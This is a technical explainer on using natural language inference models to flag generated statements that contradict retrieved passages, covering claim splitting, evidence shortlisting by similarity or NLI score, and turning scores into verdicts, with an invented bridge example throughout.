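# Using natural language inference models to filter generated explanations that contradict retrieved passages

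## What a contradiction filter does

Many systems that answer questions with a language model use retrieval-augmented generation. A search component, the retriever, picks a few passages from a document collection, and the language model writes an explanation with those passages in its input. Developers do this to base the explanation on documents they trust, but models sometimes write statements that conflict with the passages. A contradiction filter checks the explanation after the model writes it. A second, usually much smaller model compares each statement with the passages, and the system removes, rewrites or regenerates the statements that the passages contradict.

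In an invented example, a retriever returns two passages, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to lorries in 1974" and "The Birch Bridge opened in 1958". The language model then writes: "The Alder Bridge, the work of a local engineer, opened in 1931, and lorries still use it." The opening year agrees with the first passage, the claim about lorries contradicts it, and neither passage mentions the engineer. A contradiction filter should flag only the claim about lorries.

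### Why models contradict their own sources

A language model can take a fact from its input or from what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. If most of the training data about the Alder Bridge dates from before 1974, the model will readily mention lorries, whatever the passage contains. *ReDeEP* (2024) links these two sources to different parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models: certain attention heads copy information from earlier text, while the feed-forward layers mainly store learned facts.

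*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats the outcome of a conflict between context and memory as depending on two competing scores, one for the answer each source supports. Models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the context when their internal confidence is low. Documents supplied to correct a common belief therefore have the least influence where the belief is most familiar. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between context and training lowered the performance of every model tested, on every kind of task except those that need no knowledge. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes outputs that blend retrieved text inconsistently with remembered material, so that one sentence may follow the passage and the next may not.

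A model can also contradict a passage by misreading it, even without conflicting knowledge from training. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark built on financial documents, reports from manual inspection that some systems found the right table but read the wrong row, or found a paragraph about the right company but missed the time period. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a case in which Apertus, a language model run locally, answered a question comparing the gravitational-wave detectors at Hanford and Livingston. The system had retrieved the right figure, but the answer reversed the order in which the signal arrived. This is a single example from an experiment that did not try to separate the causes of errors.

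*Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a more controlled test in which the company Seekr asked models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the correct statement, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 92.5%. Accuracy fell when the models also received similar statements from other years. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current systems, but private deployments that use retrieval often run smaller open models like these.

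Checking each explanation after the model has written it is appealing because firmer instructions may not be enough to keep the model faithful to the retrieved passages. *FaithfulRAG* argues that prompts and decoding methods that force the model to follow the context do so by suppressing its own knowledge, and that this raises the risk of misinterpreting the context. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) adds that adherence can vary from one sample to the next, so a model that answers a question faithfully once may not do so again.

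### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

A contradiction filter checks generated statements against source text using a natural language inference (NLI) model. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives three probabilities, which add up to 1, for whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the hypothesis. The source text is the premise and the generated statement is the hypothesis. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used the same arrangement to check summaries, with document sentences as premises and summary sentences as hypotheses.

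The meaning of the three labels depends on the people who labelled the training data. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, one about puppies running to catch a stick as the caption that might be true, and one about pets sitting on a couch as the false caption, because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

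Textual entailment is looser than logical entailment, in which a text entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible situation where the text is true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave textual entailment an operational definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a competition between research groups. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the wording that became standard: a text T entails a hypothesis H when someone who reads T would usually conclude that H is "most likely true".

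In one of the 2005 examples, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he could have died of his wounds the following year, but the annotators counted the pair as entailment because the context makes 1993 much more likely. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, kept that rule and let annotators assume common knowledge, for instance that a capital lies in its own country. However, they required every part of the hypothesis to follow from the text. For example, a text in which a digital rights group asks the Italian government to investigate Sony does not entail that the government investigates Sony.

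Contradiction has the same two versions. In the strict one, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, rejected this as useless for practical detection and proposed that two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count, although each could have sold the other a boat. The lorries on the Alder Bridge need the looser definition too. The council might have lifted the ban in 1980, or drivers might ignore it, so logic finds no contradiction between a closure in 1974 and lorries today. A reader does. (The looser definition also assumes that both texts describe the same thing, which retrieval does not guarantee.)

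De Marneffe and colleagues also argued that contradiction is harder to detect than a lack of entailment. In one of their pairs, the text describes police defusing rockets while some 100 people work inside a plant, and the hypothesis is that 100 people were injured. The text mentions no injuries, so it clearly doesn't entail the hypothesis. To detect the contradiction, a system must infer that defused rockets do not explode and therefore hurt nobody. Contradictions were also rare, making up 72 of the 800 pairs in the 2007 test set, even though the set was built to test inference.

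The order of the two texts matters because one can entail the other without the reverse being true. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but not the other way around, since the animals might not be dogs. Similarly, the Alder passage entails "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931", but that statement doesn't entail the passage, which also mentions the closure in 1974. If a developer swapped the premise and hypothesis, the model would label correct statements neutral whenever the passage held more information than the statement, which is nearly always.

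The order of premise and hypothesis should not matter for contradiction, since two statements that cannot both be true conflict whichever comes first. But a trained classifier is not guaranteed to give the same answer in both orders. In Bowman and colleagues' training data, premises average 14.1 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and hypotheses average 8.3. Workers also wrote the hypotheses in response to the premises, so a reversed pair looks unlike the training pairs.

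### Agreement with the source and truth

An NLI model compares one text with another without checking whether either is true. Laban and colleagues point out that a summary is accurate but inconsistent with its source document when it adds correct background information missing from that document.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of facts and adherence to documents separately, and models rank quite differently on them. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on factual questions answered from memory and 36.2% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between a model's two scores means little, but the reversed ranking would be hard to explain if both tests measured the same skill.

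The distinction matters most when the source is wrong for the question. *GT-FENG* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about amounts fixed by law, where the right answer depends on which version of an article applied at the time. When the retriever supplied the versions in force today, the models gave 2,027 wrong answers, and 79.5% of these matched only versions that did not apply. In 72.8% of the wrong answers, the amount appeared in a retrieved text. A contradiction filter that compared those answers with the retrieved text would have rejected few of them.

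The filter can even make explanations less accurate. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) observes that models facing a conflict may blindly follow misleading context or wrongly rely on memory. The filter pushes towards the context in both cases. If the council did reopen the Alder Bridge to lorries in 1990 and the passage is out of date, the filter, working as designed, removes the true statement about lorries because the passage contradicts it. The filter is therefore worth running only over sources that the developer would be content to see repeated.

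### The five steps

The filter first splits the explanation into statements to check one at a time. The sentence about the Alder Bridge yields three: the Alder Bridge opened in 1931, lorries still use the Alder Bridge, and a local engineer designed the Alder Bridge. Each statement must name the bridge because the NLI model can't match "it" alone to anything in the passage.

Next, the filter selects candidate evidence, the few pieces of source text to compare with each statement, usually those most similar to it. Here it should always select the Alder passage. But the Birch passage is also similar, with the same verb and a different year, and a system that selected it might compare 1958 with 1931.

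Then the NLI model scores each pair. In the simplest version the contradiction score is the probability of the contradiction label:

c(e, s) = P(contradiction | premise = e, hypothesis = s)

where e is the candidate evidence and s the statement. With the Alder passage as evidence, a well-behaved model might return numbers like these, which are as invented as the bridge:

| Statement | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
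|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lorries still use the Alder Bridge. | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| A local engineer designed the Alder Bridge. | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The fourth step compares the score with a threshold. The filter flags only the statement about lorries at a threshold of 0.5 and would flag nothing at 0.95.

Finally, the system acts on the flag. It can delete the flagged statement, which leaves "The Alder Bridge, the work of a local engineer, opened in 1931." It can rewrite the statement to give the 1974 closure. Or it can have the language model generate a new explanation and repeat the whole check.

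### The contradiction filter and the support check

The mention of a local engineer passes all five steps because the passages neither contradict nor support it. A contradiction filter lets unsupported additions like this through by design. A support check is stricter and rejects every statement that the source does not entail. It uses the entailment column of the table, and removes both the lorries and the engineer.

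Whether a contradiction filter or a support check is the better choice depends on what the explanations add to the sources. Explanations often need material that the sources leave out, such as the definition of a term or a step that links two facts, and a support check will remove much of it. But a model can also make up claims about things the sources don't cover, and a contradiction filter can't catch those because no passage contradicts them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with trap questions about supplied documents. With 32,000 tokens of context, 17 of the models fabricated answers to more than a quarter of the questions even at their best settings, and only two fabricated answers to less than 5%.

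Annotators agree more on some of these labels than on others. When Bowman and colleagues had several annotators label the same pairs, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Giampiccolo and colleagues dropped 19.2% of their pairs because annotators disagreed, generally over hypotheses that were more specific than the text, which are similar to unsupported additions. A support check therefore has to classify many cases on which careful readers disagree, and a contradiction filter somewhat fewer, at least on short, simple texts like photo captions.

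Neither kind of NLI check detects what an explanation leaves out. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and learns only that the company faced challenges. Because such an answer can agree with the source, their scoring uses a separate test to disqualify answers that do not address the request.

Published results mix the two standards, often under one name, either "consistency" or "faithfulness". Laban and colleagues label a summary inconsistent if it contradicts the document or adds to it, so their benchmark tests for support. Cheng and colleagues use both standards in one suite. For questions about images, a response fails the no-contradiction verdict only if it conflicts with the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts. For answers about documents, a response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim,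 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. Its failed responses include contradictions, unsupported additions and evasive answers in unknown proportions, and a contradiction filter could have caught only the contradictions.

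## Splitting the text and choosing evidence by similarity

An NLI model can compare only the two texts it receives. If the filter splits a statement badly or leaves the relevant source sentence off the shortlist, later steps cannot correct the error.

### Sentences or single claims

Splitting an explanation at the ends of sentences takes the least computation, because ordinary software can do it without a language model. But one sentence can hold several claims, like the one about the Alder Bridge, which covers the bridge's designer, opening and traffic. A sentence that joins claims with "and" is false if any one of them is, so a perfect NLI model would flag the whole sentence, but real checkers are less reliable. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which a multi-part claim was left unsplit and the checker counted it as supported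 when the evidence supported only part of it. Even a correct flag on a whole sentence doesn't show which claim is wrong, so deleting the sentence about the Alder Bridge also deletes the correct opening year.

Splitting text into single claims usually takes a language model and some check on its output. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses grammar for the check. It parses each claim and flags it if a conjunction joins two clauses that each have a subject and a verb, or if the claim contains an adverbial clause or a relative clause with its own subject. "Paris and Berlin" passes, because joining two nouns adds no second assertion. On 200 hand-inspected claims, the rule wrongly flagged 4%, compared with 19% for a search for "and", "but", "because" and "so". As worded, though, the rule would miss two verbs that share a subject, as in "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to lorries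 in 1974".

Language models and people split text in much the same way. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers, ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 sentences and fewer for 18.

Whether splitting improves the verdicts is much less clear. *MiniCheck* (2024), which tests models that check text against documents, found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed changes for specialised checkers. Splitting each claim into two to four smaller facts also multiplied time and cost by the same factor, and the paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights every verdict category equally, by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also on numerical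 claims, found that splitting made verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions about side issues drew the model away from the central fact.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for this disagreement. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each claim separately. A language model then judged the rumours either with each claim next to its own evidence or with the full evidence repeated after every claim. Splitting significantly improved performance only when each claim had its own evidence. With repeated evidence, splitting did not help and often made performance worse, including on two other datasets. This fits the *MiniCheck* result, since that experiment checked every small fact against the same whole document.

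Splitting text into claims is probably worthwhile only if the filter then searches for evidence for each claim separately. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that a fixed splitting policy may work poorly when some inputs are much denser with facts than others. A reasonable compromise is to split the text into sentences and divide further only those that make more than one assertion.

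### Statements that cannot be checked

Some sentences in an explanation make no factual claim, but an NLI model still returns three probabilities for them. In *Factcheck-Bench*, annotators found a factual statement in 277 of 311 sentences, which leaves 11% with nothing to check. After the sentences were split into claims, the annotators labelled 661 of 678 claims as factual and the rest as opinions, non-claims or "other". A classifier that called every one of these claims factual would be right 97.5% of the time, so high accuracy on this step means little. Explanations written to teach or advise probably contain more uncheckable sentences than answers to factual questions.

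The filter can skip advice such as "Check the weight limit before you cross" because it is neither true nor false. Analogies are harder to handle because an NLI model may treat them as literal claims. If an explanation compares the deck of a bridge to washing on a line, the model could label it as contradicting a source sentence about the bridge's steel deck.

Hedges need the most care. The passage about the Alder Bridge closing to lorries in 1974 arguably contradicts "Lorries may still use the bridge" if "may" expresses permission, but not if it expresses uncertainty. Splitting can also remove a hedge. If the splitter shortens "Some residents believe that lorries still use the bridge" to "Lorries still use the bridge", the filter will flag a claim that the explanation doesn't make. The splitter should keep words such as "may" and "some residents believe" attached to the claim they qualify.

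### Pronouns and other missing context

Tran and colleagues illustrate the pronoun problem with a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. The language model splits it at "and", and the second claim becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." The split passes their check for lost names because the first claim contains "Albert Einstein", and the check requires only that each name in the original appear in at least one claim. A separate check on each claim detects the pronoun, and a repair step replaces it with the name.

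Like pronouns, phrases such as "the study" or "the decision" can refer to something outside the sentence. *TriQua* (2026) gives a language model a checklist for reading a claim on its own, which also covers these phrases when the claim doesn't identify which study or decision is meant. Well-known unique things, such as the Moon, are exempt. The model also receives the original text and, where there is one, the user's question. The question matters for explanations because a user may ask when the Alder Bridge opened and get the reply "It opened in 1931", which doesn't name the bridge. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, includes the claim "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women", where even the surrounding text doesn't show who "we" refers to. It means Nigeria, which a reader can tell only from knowing that the speaker was a Nigerian presidential candidate.

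How much context to restore is a matter of judgement. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In its example, a claim about John Smith's view of government regulations has lost the area of policy it referred to. A checker might find that Smith opposed regulation of AI or healthcare and judge the claim false, even though this doesn't conflict with the original sentence. In a contradiction filter, the splitting step would then have created a false contradiction.

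Rewriting can also improve the search for evidence. The method in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) changed 21 of 149 sentences, and keyword search then found better evidence for 17 of them. But the rewriting model can make mistakes. If the model wrongly replaces "it" with "the Birch Bridge", the filter checks the wrong claim and may delete a correct sentence.

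Source text has the same weakness. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence from fact-checking articles, notes that sentences copied verbatim may contain pronouns that make no sense outside the article. It has a language model rewrite each sentence using the surrounding text. A developer can do this once per document, before any user asks a question. But the filter then compares explanations with a paraphrase of the source, and an error in the paraphrase will look like an error in the explanation. Adding the document's title or the previous sentence to each piece of source text is cruder but safer.

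### SummaC and the comparison of every pair

Once both texts are split, the simplest approach is to compare every statement with every source sentence, as Laban and colleagues did in SummaC in 2021. Earlier attempts to check summaries with NLI models had performed poorly, in one case reaching 52% accuracy when guessing would give about 50%. Those attempts gave the model a whole document as the premise, whereas NLI models mostly learn from single sentences.

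SummaC splits the document into M sentences and the summary into N, runs the NLI model on all M × N pairs and puts the entailment probabilities in a matrix. In the paper's example, the document has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which is wrong:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
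| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler of the paper's two methods takes the maximum of each column, which is the strongest support that any document sentence gives to that summary sentence. Here the maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The method then averages them:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

where Eᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j. When the same NLI model received the full document and the full summary as one pair, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, and so missed the error. A contradiction filter can use the same matrix with contradiction probabilities. It should stop before the average, though, because it needs a verdict on each statement and an average lets good sentences hide a bad one.

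A maximum depends on a single pair, so one outlying score can decide the result. The second method therefore sorts each column's scores into 50 equal bins and passes the counts through a small trained layer, which learns how much weight to give each range of scores. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets of summaries, against 72.1% for the maximum and 69.4% for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

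Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the text units. These are the simpler method's balanced accuracies, in percent, with two NLI models. One was trained on MNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs, and the other on MNLI plus VitaminC, a collection built around small factual edits to Wikipedia.

| Source unit | Summary unit | MNLI | MNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4 | 72.1 |
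| Whole document | Sentence | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Sentence | Whole summary | 58.7 | 68.4 |

With the MNLI model, going from whole texts to sentence pairs raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%, and the paper recommends sentence pairs because of results like this. In the last column, however, splitting the source brings almost no benefit, and the best figure comes from pairing whole documents with single sentences. The need for small source units therefore depends partly on how the NLI model was trained, and a developer with a newer model should test it again. Both columns show that the source unit should not be smaller than the summary unit, since one source sentence can rarely support a whole summary.

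The experiments on NLI categories are directly relevant to contradiction filters. With the trained layer and the MNLI model, the contradiction probabilities alone and the entailment probabilities alone each gave 72.6%, and the two together gave 73.0%. With the MNLI and VitaminC model, contradiction alone gave 72.5% and entailment alone 74.4%. Contradiction came surprisingly close to entailment, given that the benchmark also counts unsupported additions as errors. A plain threshold on the highest contradiction score might not do as well, because the trained layer uses the whole distribution of scores.

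Comparing every pair is slow. With documents averaging 33.2 sentences, SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute on one graphics card, while a similar NLI model that read each document in one pass processed 6,200.

### Shortlists by cosine similarity

Most of that work is wasted. In the SummaC example, nine of the 12 pairs score 0.04 or less. Similarity search is meant to find the useful pairs first, with much less computation.

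An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them for bge-base-en-v1.5, a common choice in this research). Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter computes this value between a statement and every piece of source text, then keeps the k pieces with the highest values as candidate evidence, a step called top-k selection.

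The saving comes from reading each text only once. An NLI model has to process the two texts of a pair together, so the number of runs grows with the number of pairs. Suppose that an explanation has ten sentences that split into 30 claims, and that the retriever supplied five passages of 20 sentences each, or 100 source sentences in all:

| Method | NLI calls |
|---|---|
| Every claim with every source sentence | 30 × 100 = 3,000 |
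| Five most similar source sentences per claim | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| One most similar source sentence per claim | 30 × 1 = 30 |

The shortlist also takes 130 runs of the embedding model, 100 of which the developer can do in advance, and 3,000 cosines, which take almost no computation. In *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a model that reads both texts together was at least 200 times slower than the vector calculation. Even so, checking all 3,000 pairs at SummaC's speed would take at most about 13 seconds. That is too long for a user waiting for a reply, but acceptable for a developer checking explanations before publishing them.

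Increasing k takes little extra compute and can raise recall. In a study on the SciFact and CliniFact datasets, recall was 0.56 with one sentence of evidence and 0.94 with five, but the Guardrails AI validator, a ready-made filter, uses one passage by default.

Many systems add keyword search, usually with BM25, which scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search is good at finding exact names and numbers, while embeddings can match "lorries" with "trucks". A common way to combine the two is reciprocal rank fusion, which ranks texts only by their positions in the two result lists. A text in position r of a list typically gets a score of 1/(60 + r), and the system adds each text's scores from both lists and sorts by the total.

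N. Sahoo and colleagues compared such shortlists in *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen*, written for a competition in which systems had to find medical papers that contradict a given sentence. They developed their system on 188 scientific claims, 64 of them with contradicting evidence, and measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the first correct result is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second. With 500 candidates per claim and an NLI model to classify them, keyword search alone scored 0.109 on contradictions, and combining it with embeddings scored 0.385. They then used 1,000 candidates and kept only sentences with a negation phrase such as "no evidence of". With these changes, keyword search scored 0.750 and embeddings alone 0.766.

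Since they changed the depth and the filter together, the results don't show how much each contributed. A negation filter is also risky outside medicine. For example, it would discard "The Alder Bridge closed to lorries in 1974" because the sentence contains no negation. In the competition, with some 30 million documents to search, the system's F1 for contradictions (a combination of precision and recall) was only 8.57 out of 100, though this was the second-highest among the teams.

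### When the most similar sentence is the wrong one

Similarity search relies on contradictions resembling the statement they contradict, and on average they do. Xu and colleagues measured cosine similarity in the photo-caption pairs that Bowman and colleagues collected, and found averages of 0.55 for contradicting pairs, 0.77 for entailing pairs and 0.38 for random pairs. A contradiction should therefore rank above unrelated text but below text that agrees with the statement.

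They showed the effect of this order on a collection of debate arguments, where the task was to find the counter-argument to a given argument. As the number of paraphrases of each argument in the collection rose from one to three, the NDCG@10 score for cosine search fell from 56.1 to 26.7, because the paraphrases pushed the counter-arguments down the list. NDCG@10 has a maximum of 100 and is higher when correct results are nearer the top of the first ten. This problem should affect a contradiction filter less, because a consistent source contains few sentences that agree with a false statement. It arises when the retrieved passages disagree with each other, for example because one of them is out of date.

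A more common problem is sentences that resemble the statement without settling it. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, give the extreme case of a sentence announcing that the text will later discuss whether some claim holds. That sentence repeats the whole claim but is neutral towards it. In a less extreme case, the statement might be "Lorries still use the Alder Bridge" and the source might contain two sentences: "The council once counted the lorries that use the Alder Bridge" and "Since 1974, heavy goods vehicles have had to take the ring road." The first would probably rank higher, but only the second conflicts with the statement. The second shares almost no words with the statement and doesn't mention the bridge, so even if the filter finds it, the NLI model may need the preceding sentence to detect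 the conflict.

A larger k helps include relevant evidence that similarity ranks too low, and overlapping blocks of two or three sentences help keep a sentence with the neighbour needed to interpret it. In the SummaC experiments, two-sentence source blocks did slightly better than single sentences with both NLI models.

### Ranking evidence by NLI score

Another remedy is to use the NLI model to choose the evidence. Schuster and colleagues score every source sentence against the statement, then rank the sentences once by entailment and once by contradiction. Neutral sentences rank low in both, however similar they are to the statement. They tested this on ContractNLI, a set of contracts averaging 80 sentences in which annotators had marked the evidence for each statement. When each method accepted enough sentences to find 80% of the marked evidence, 41.2% of the sentences accepted using the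 NLI ranking were relevant, compared with 31.1% for SentenceT5, the best embedding model, 8.3% for an older embedding model, and 5.7% for a word-matching method.

They then ran the NLI model again, using the K sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores as one premise. They did this once with each group first and averaged the two results. With K = 5, F1 for contradictions rose from 0.257 to 0.404. Combining the strongest evidence on both sides evidently helps the model distinguish entailment from contradiction.

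More recent work found the opposite about ranking. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, took 1,000 claims, each with a set of candidate sentences (13 to 42 on average, depending on the dataset), and measured how far down the list a reader must go to have enough evidence for a verdict. Their version of MRR is 1 if the reader never has to read an unnecessary sentence. The results depend heavily on how many sentences the verdict needs:

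| Ranking method | All claims | One sentence needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI score | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence at a time | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Alt and colleagues suggest that NLI models give low scores to sentences that contain only part of the evidence. For example, one claim is that the album "Telos" was by a band formed in New York City. One source sentence names the band and another gives its home as Indianapolis. Neither sentence contradicts the claim on its own, so an NLI model can reasonably label both neutral, while a similarity search finds them through the words they share with the claim. GPT-4o did best because it chose each sentence by considering those it had already picked.

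The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Schuster and colleagues observed that most sentences in their documents made sense alone, which suits a method that scores each sentence separately. Alt and colleagues used a stronger embedding model. Their NLI method also predicted whether the claim was true or false before ranking all the sentences by that label, so a wrong prediction spoiled the whole ranking.

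For a contradiction filter, the newer result supports using a similarity shortlist, at least where evidence is spread over several sentences. Ranking by NLI score also requires running the NLI model on every pair, which the shortlist is meant to avoid. If the source is short enough to compare every pair anyway, the NLI ranking needs no extra model runs, and the filter can take candidates from both lists.

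### Retrieval trained to find contradictions

A third approach changes the vectors so that a fast search can find contradictory texts as well as similar ones. Xu and colleagues argue that cosine similarity can't do this even in principle. If two paraphrases both contradict a third text, their vectors must both be close to that text's vector for the search to find the contradictions. The paraphrases' vectors are then also close to each other, so the search would wrongly treat the paraphrases as contradicting each other.

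Their method, SparseCL, keeps the ordinary embedding and trains a second one. The idea is that a paraphrase changes many features of a sentence a little, while a contradiction changes a few features a lot. Training rewards the second model when the difference between two contradicting texts is concentrated in a few of its numbers. The Hoyer measure expresses this concentration for a difference x with D numbers:

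H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length. H is 1 if the whole difference lies in one coordinate and 0 if it is spread evenly across all of them. The final score is the cosine similarity plus α times H, with α tuned on validation data. Cosine similarity finds texts on the same subject, and H is supposed to pick out those that disagree.

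Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, use a different second term, which they call the clash. Their model describes each text by n slots. Each slot c has a commitment a, between 0 and 1, for whether the text fills the slot, and a value v for what it fills it with. For a query q and a stored text d:

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_c(q) · a_c(d) · ‖v_c(q) − v_c(d)‖²

The method is designed so that two texts clash when they fill the same slot with different values, while a fact that only one of them mentions adds almost nothing to the clash. "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" should clash with a sentence that gives 1,400 residents, but not with one that adds that the town had 200 dogs. The squared distance expands into products of a query part and a stored part, so the full score becomes a single inner product (the numerator of the cosine formula), and standard search software can apply it to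 a whole collection. SparseCL instead has to fetch 1,000 texts by cosine similarity and re-rank them.

MOLDCAST and SparseCL both scored very well on the benchmarks Xu and colleagues built by having GPT-4 rewrite passages as paraphrases and contradictions. Banerjee and Usbeck then replaced what the models had learned about each query with an average over all queries. MOLDCAST kept 79% of its gain over cosine on the MSMARCO rewrites and 95% on the HotpotQA rewrites, while SparseCL kept 28% and 63%, so much of the apparent skill came from recognising the style of generated contradictions. To remove this shortcut, Banerjee and Usbeck built a new test from real Wikipedia edits. Each query paraphrases one version of a sentence, and the method must rank the other version, which contradicts the query, higher.

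| Method | GPT-4 rewrites of MSMARCO (NDCG@10) | GPT-4 rewrites of HotpotQA (NDCG@10) | Wikipedia edits (contradiction ranked above paraphrased sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.600 | 0.597 | 1.2% |
| SparseCL | 0.909 | 0.966 | 12.1% |
| MOLDCAST | 0.927 | 0.957 | 39.9% |

Even MOLDCAST gets most of these wrong, and its success is narrow. In 61% of the test queries the edit changed a number, and the model's values turned out to identify which numbers a sentence contains. They don't reflect the size of those numbers, so "about 1,200" conflicts with "1,250" as much as 1,200 does with 9,000. The trained models also fill every slot for every text, which is not how the slots were designed to work.

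The Wikipedia test is harder than a filter's actual task. A filter only needs the contradicting sentence to be among the k candidates, not ranked first. Two nearly identical versions would usually both be in the top five, where the NLI model can tell them apart. When there are only a few retrieved passages to search, a larger k is therefore the simpler fix. Contradiction retrieval is more useful when a developer wants to check explanations against a whole document collection, including documents that the retriever never gave to the language model.

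## Turning entailment scores into a verdict on each statement

The NLI model gives three probabilities for each piece of candidate evidence, so a statement with five pieces has 15 probabilities. The filter must reduce these to one verdict, and a poor rule for doing so can give the wrong verdict even when the NLI model is good.

Suppose the shortlist for the Alder Bridge explanation has three source sentences. "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to lorries in 1974" is the useful one. "The council once counted the lorries that use the Alder Bridge" shares many words with the claim about lorries but doesn't show whether it is true, and "The Birch Bridge opened in 1958" describes another bridge. The probabilities below are invented. Relevance is the similarity search score, from 0 to 1.

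| Statement | Source sentence | Relevance | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. | Alder | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | Birch | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| | Council | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Lorries still use the Alder Bridge. | Council | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| | Alder | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| | Birch | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
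| A local engineer designed the Alder Bridge. | Alder | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| | Council | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| | Birch | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The 0.60 in the second row is a mistake by the NLI model, which has matched the opening years of two different bridges.

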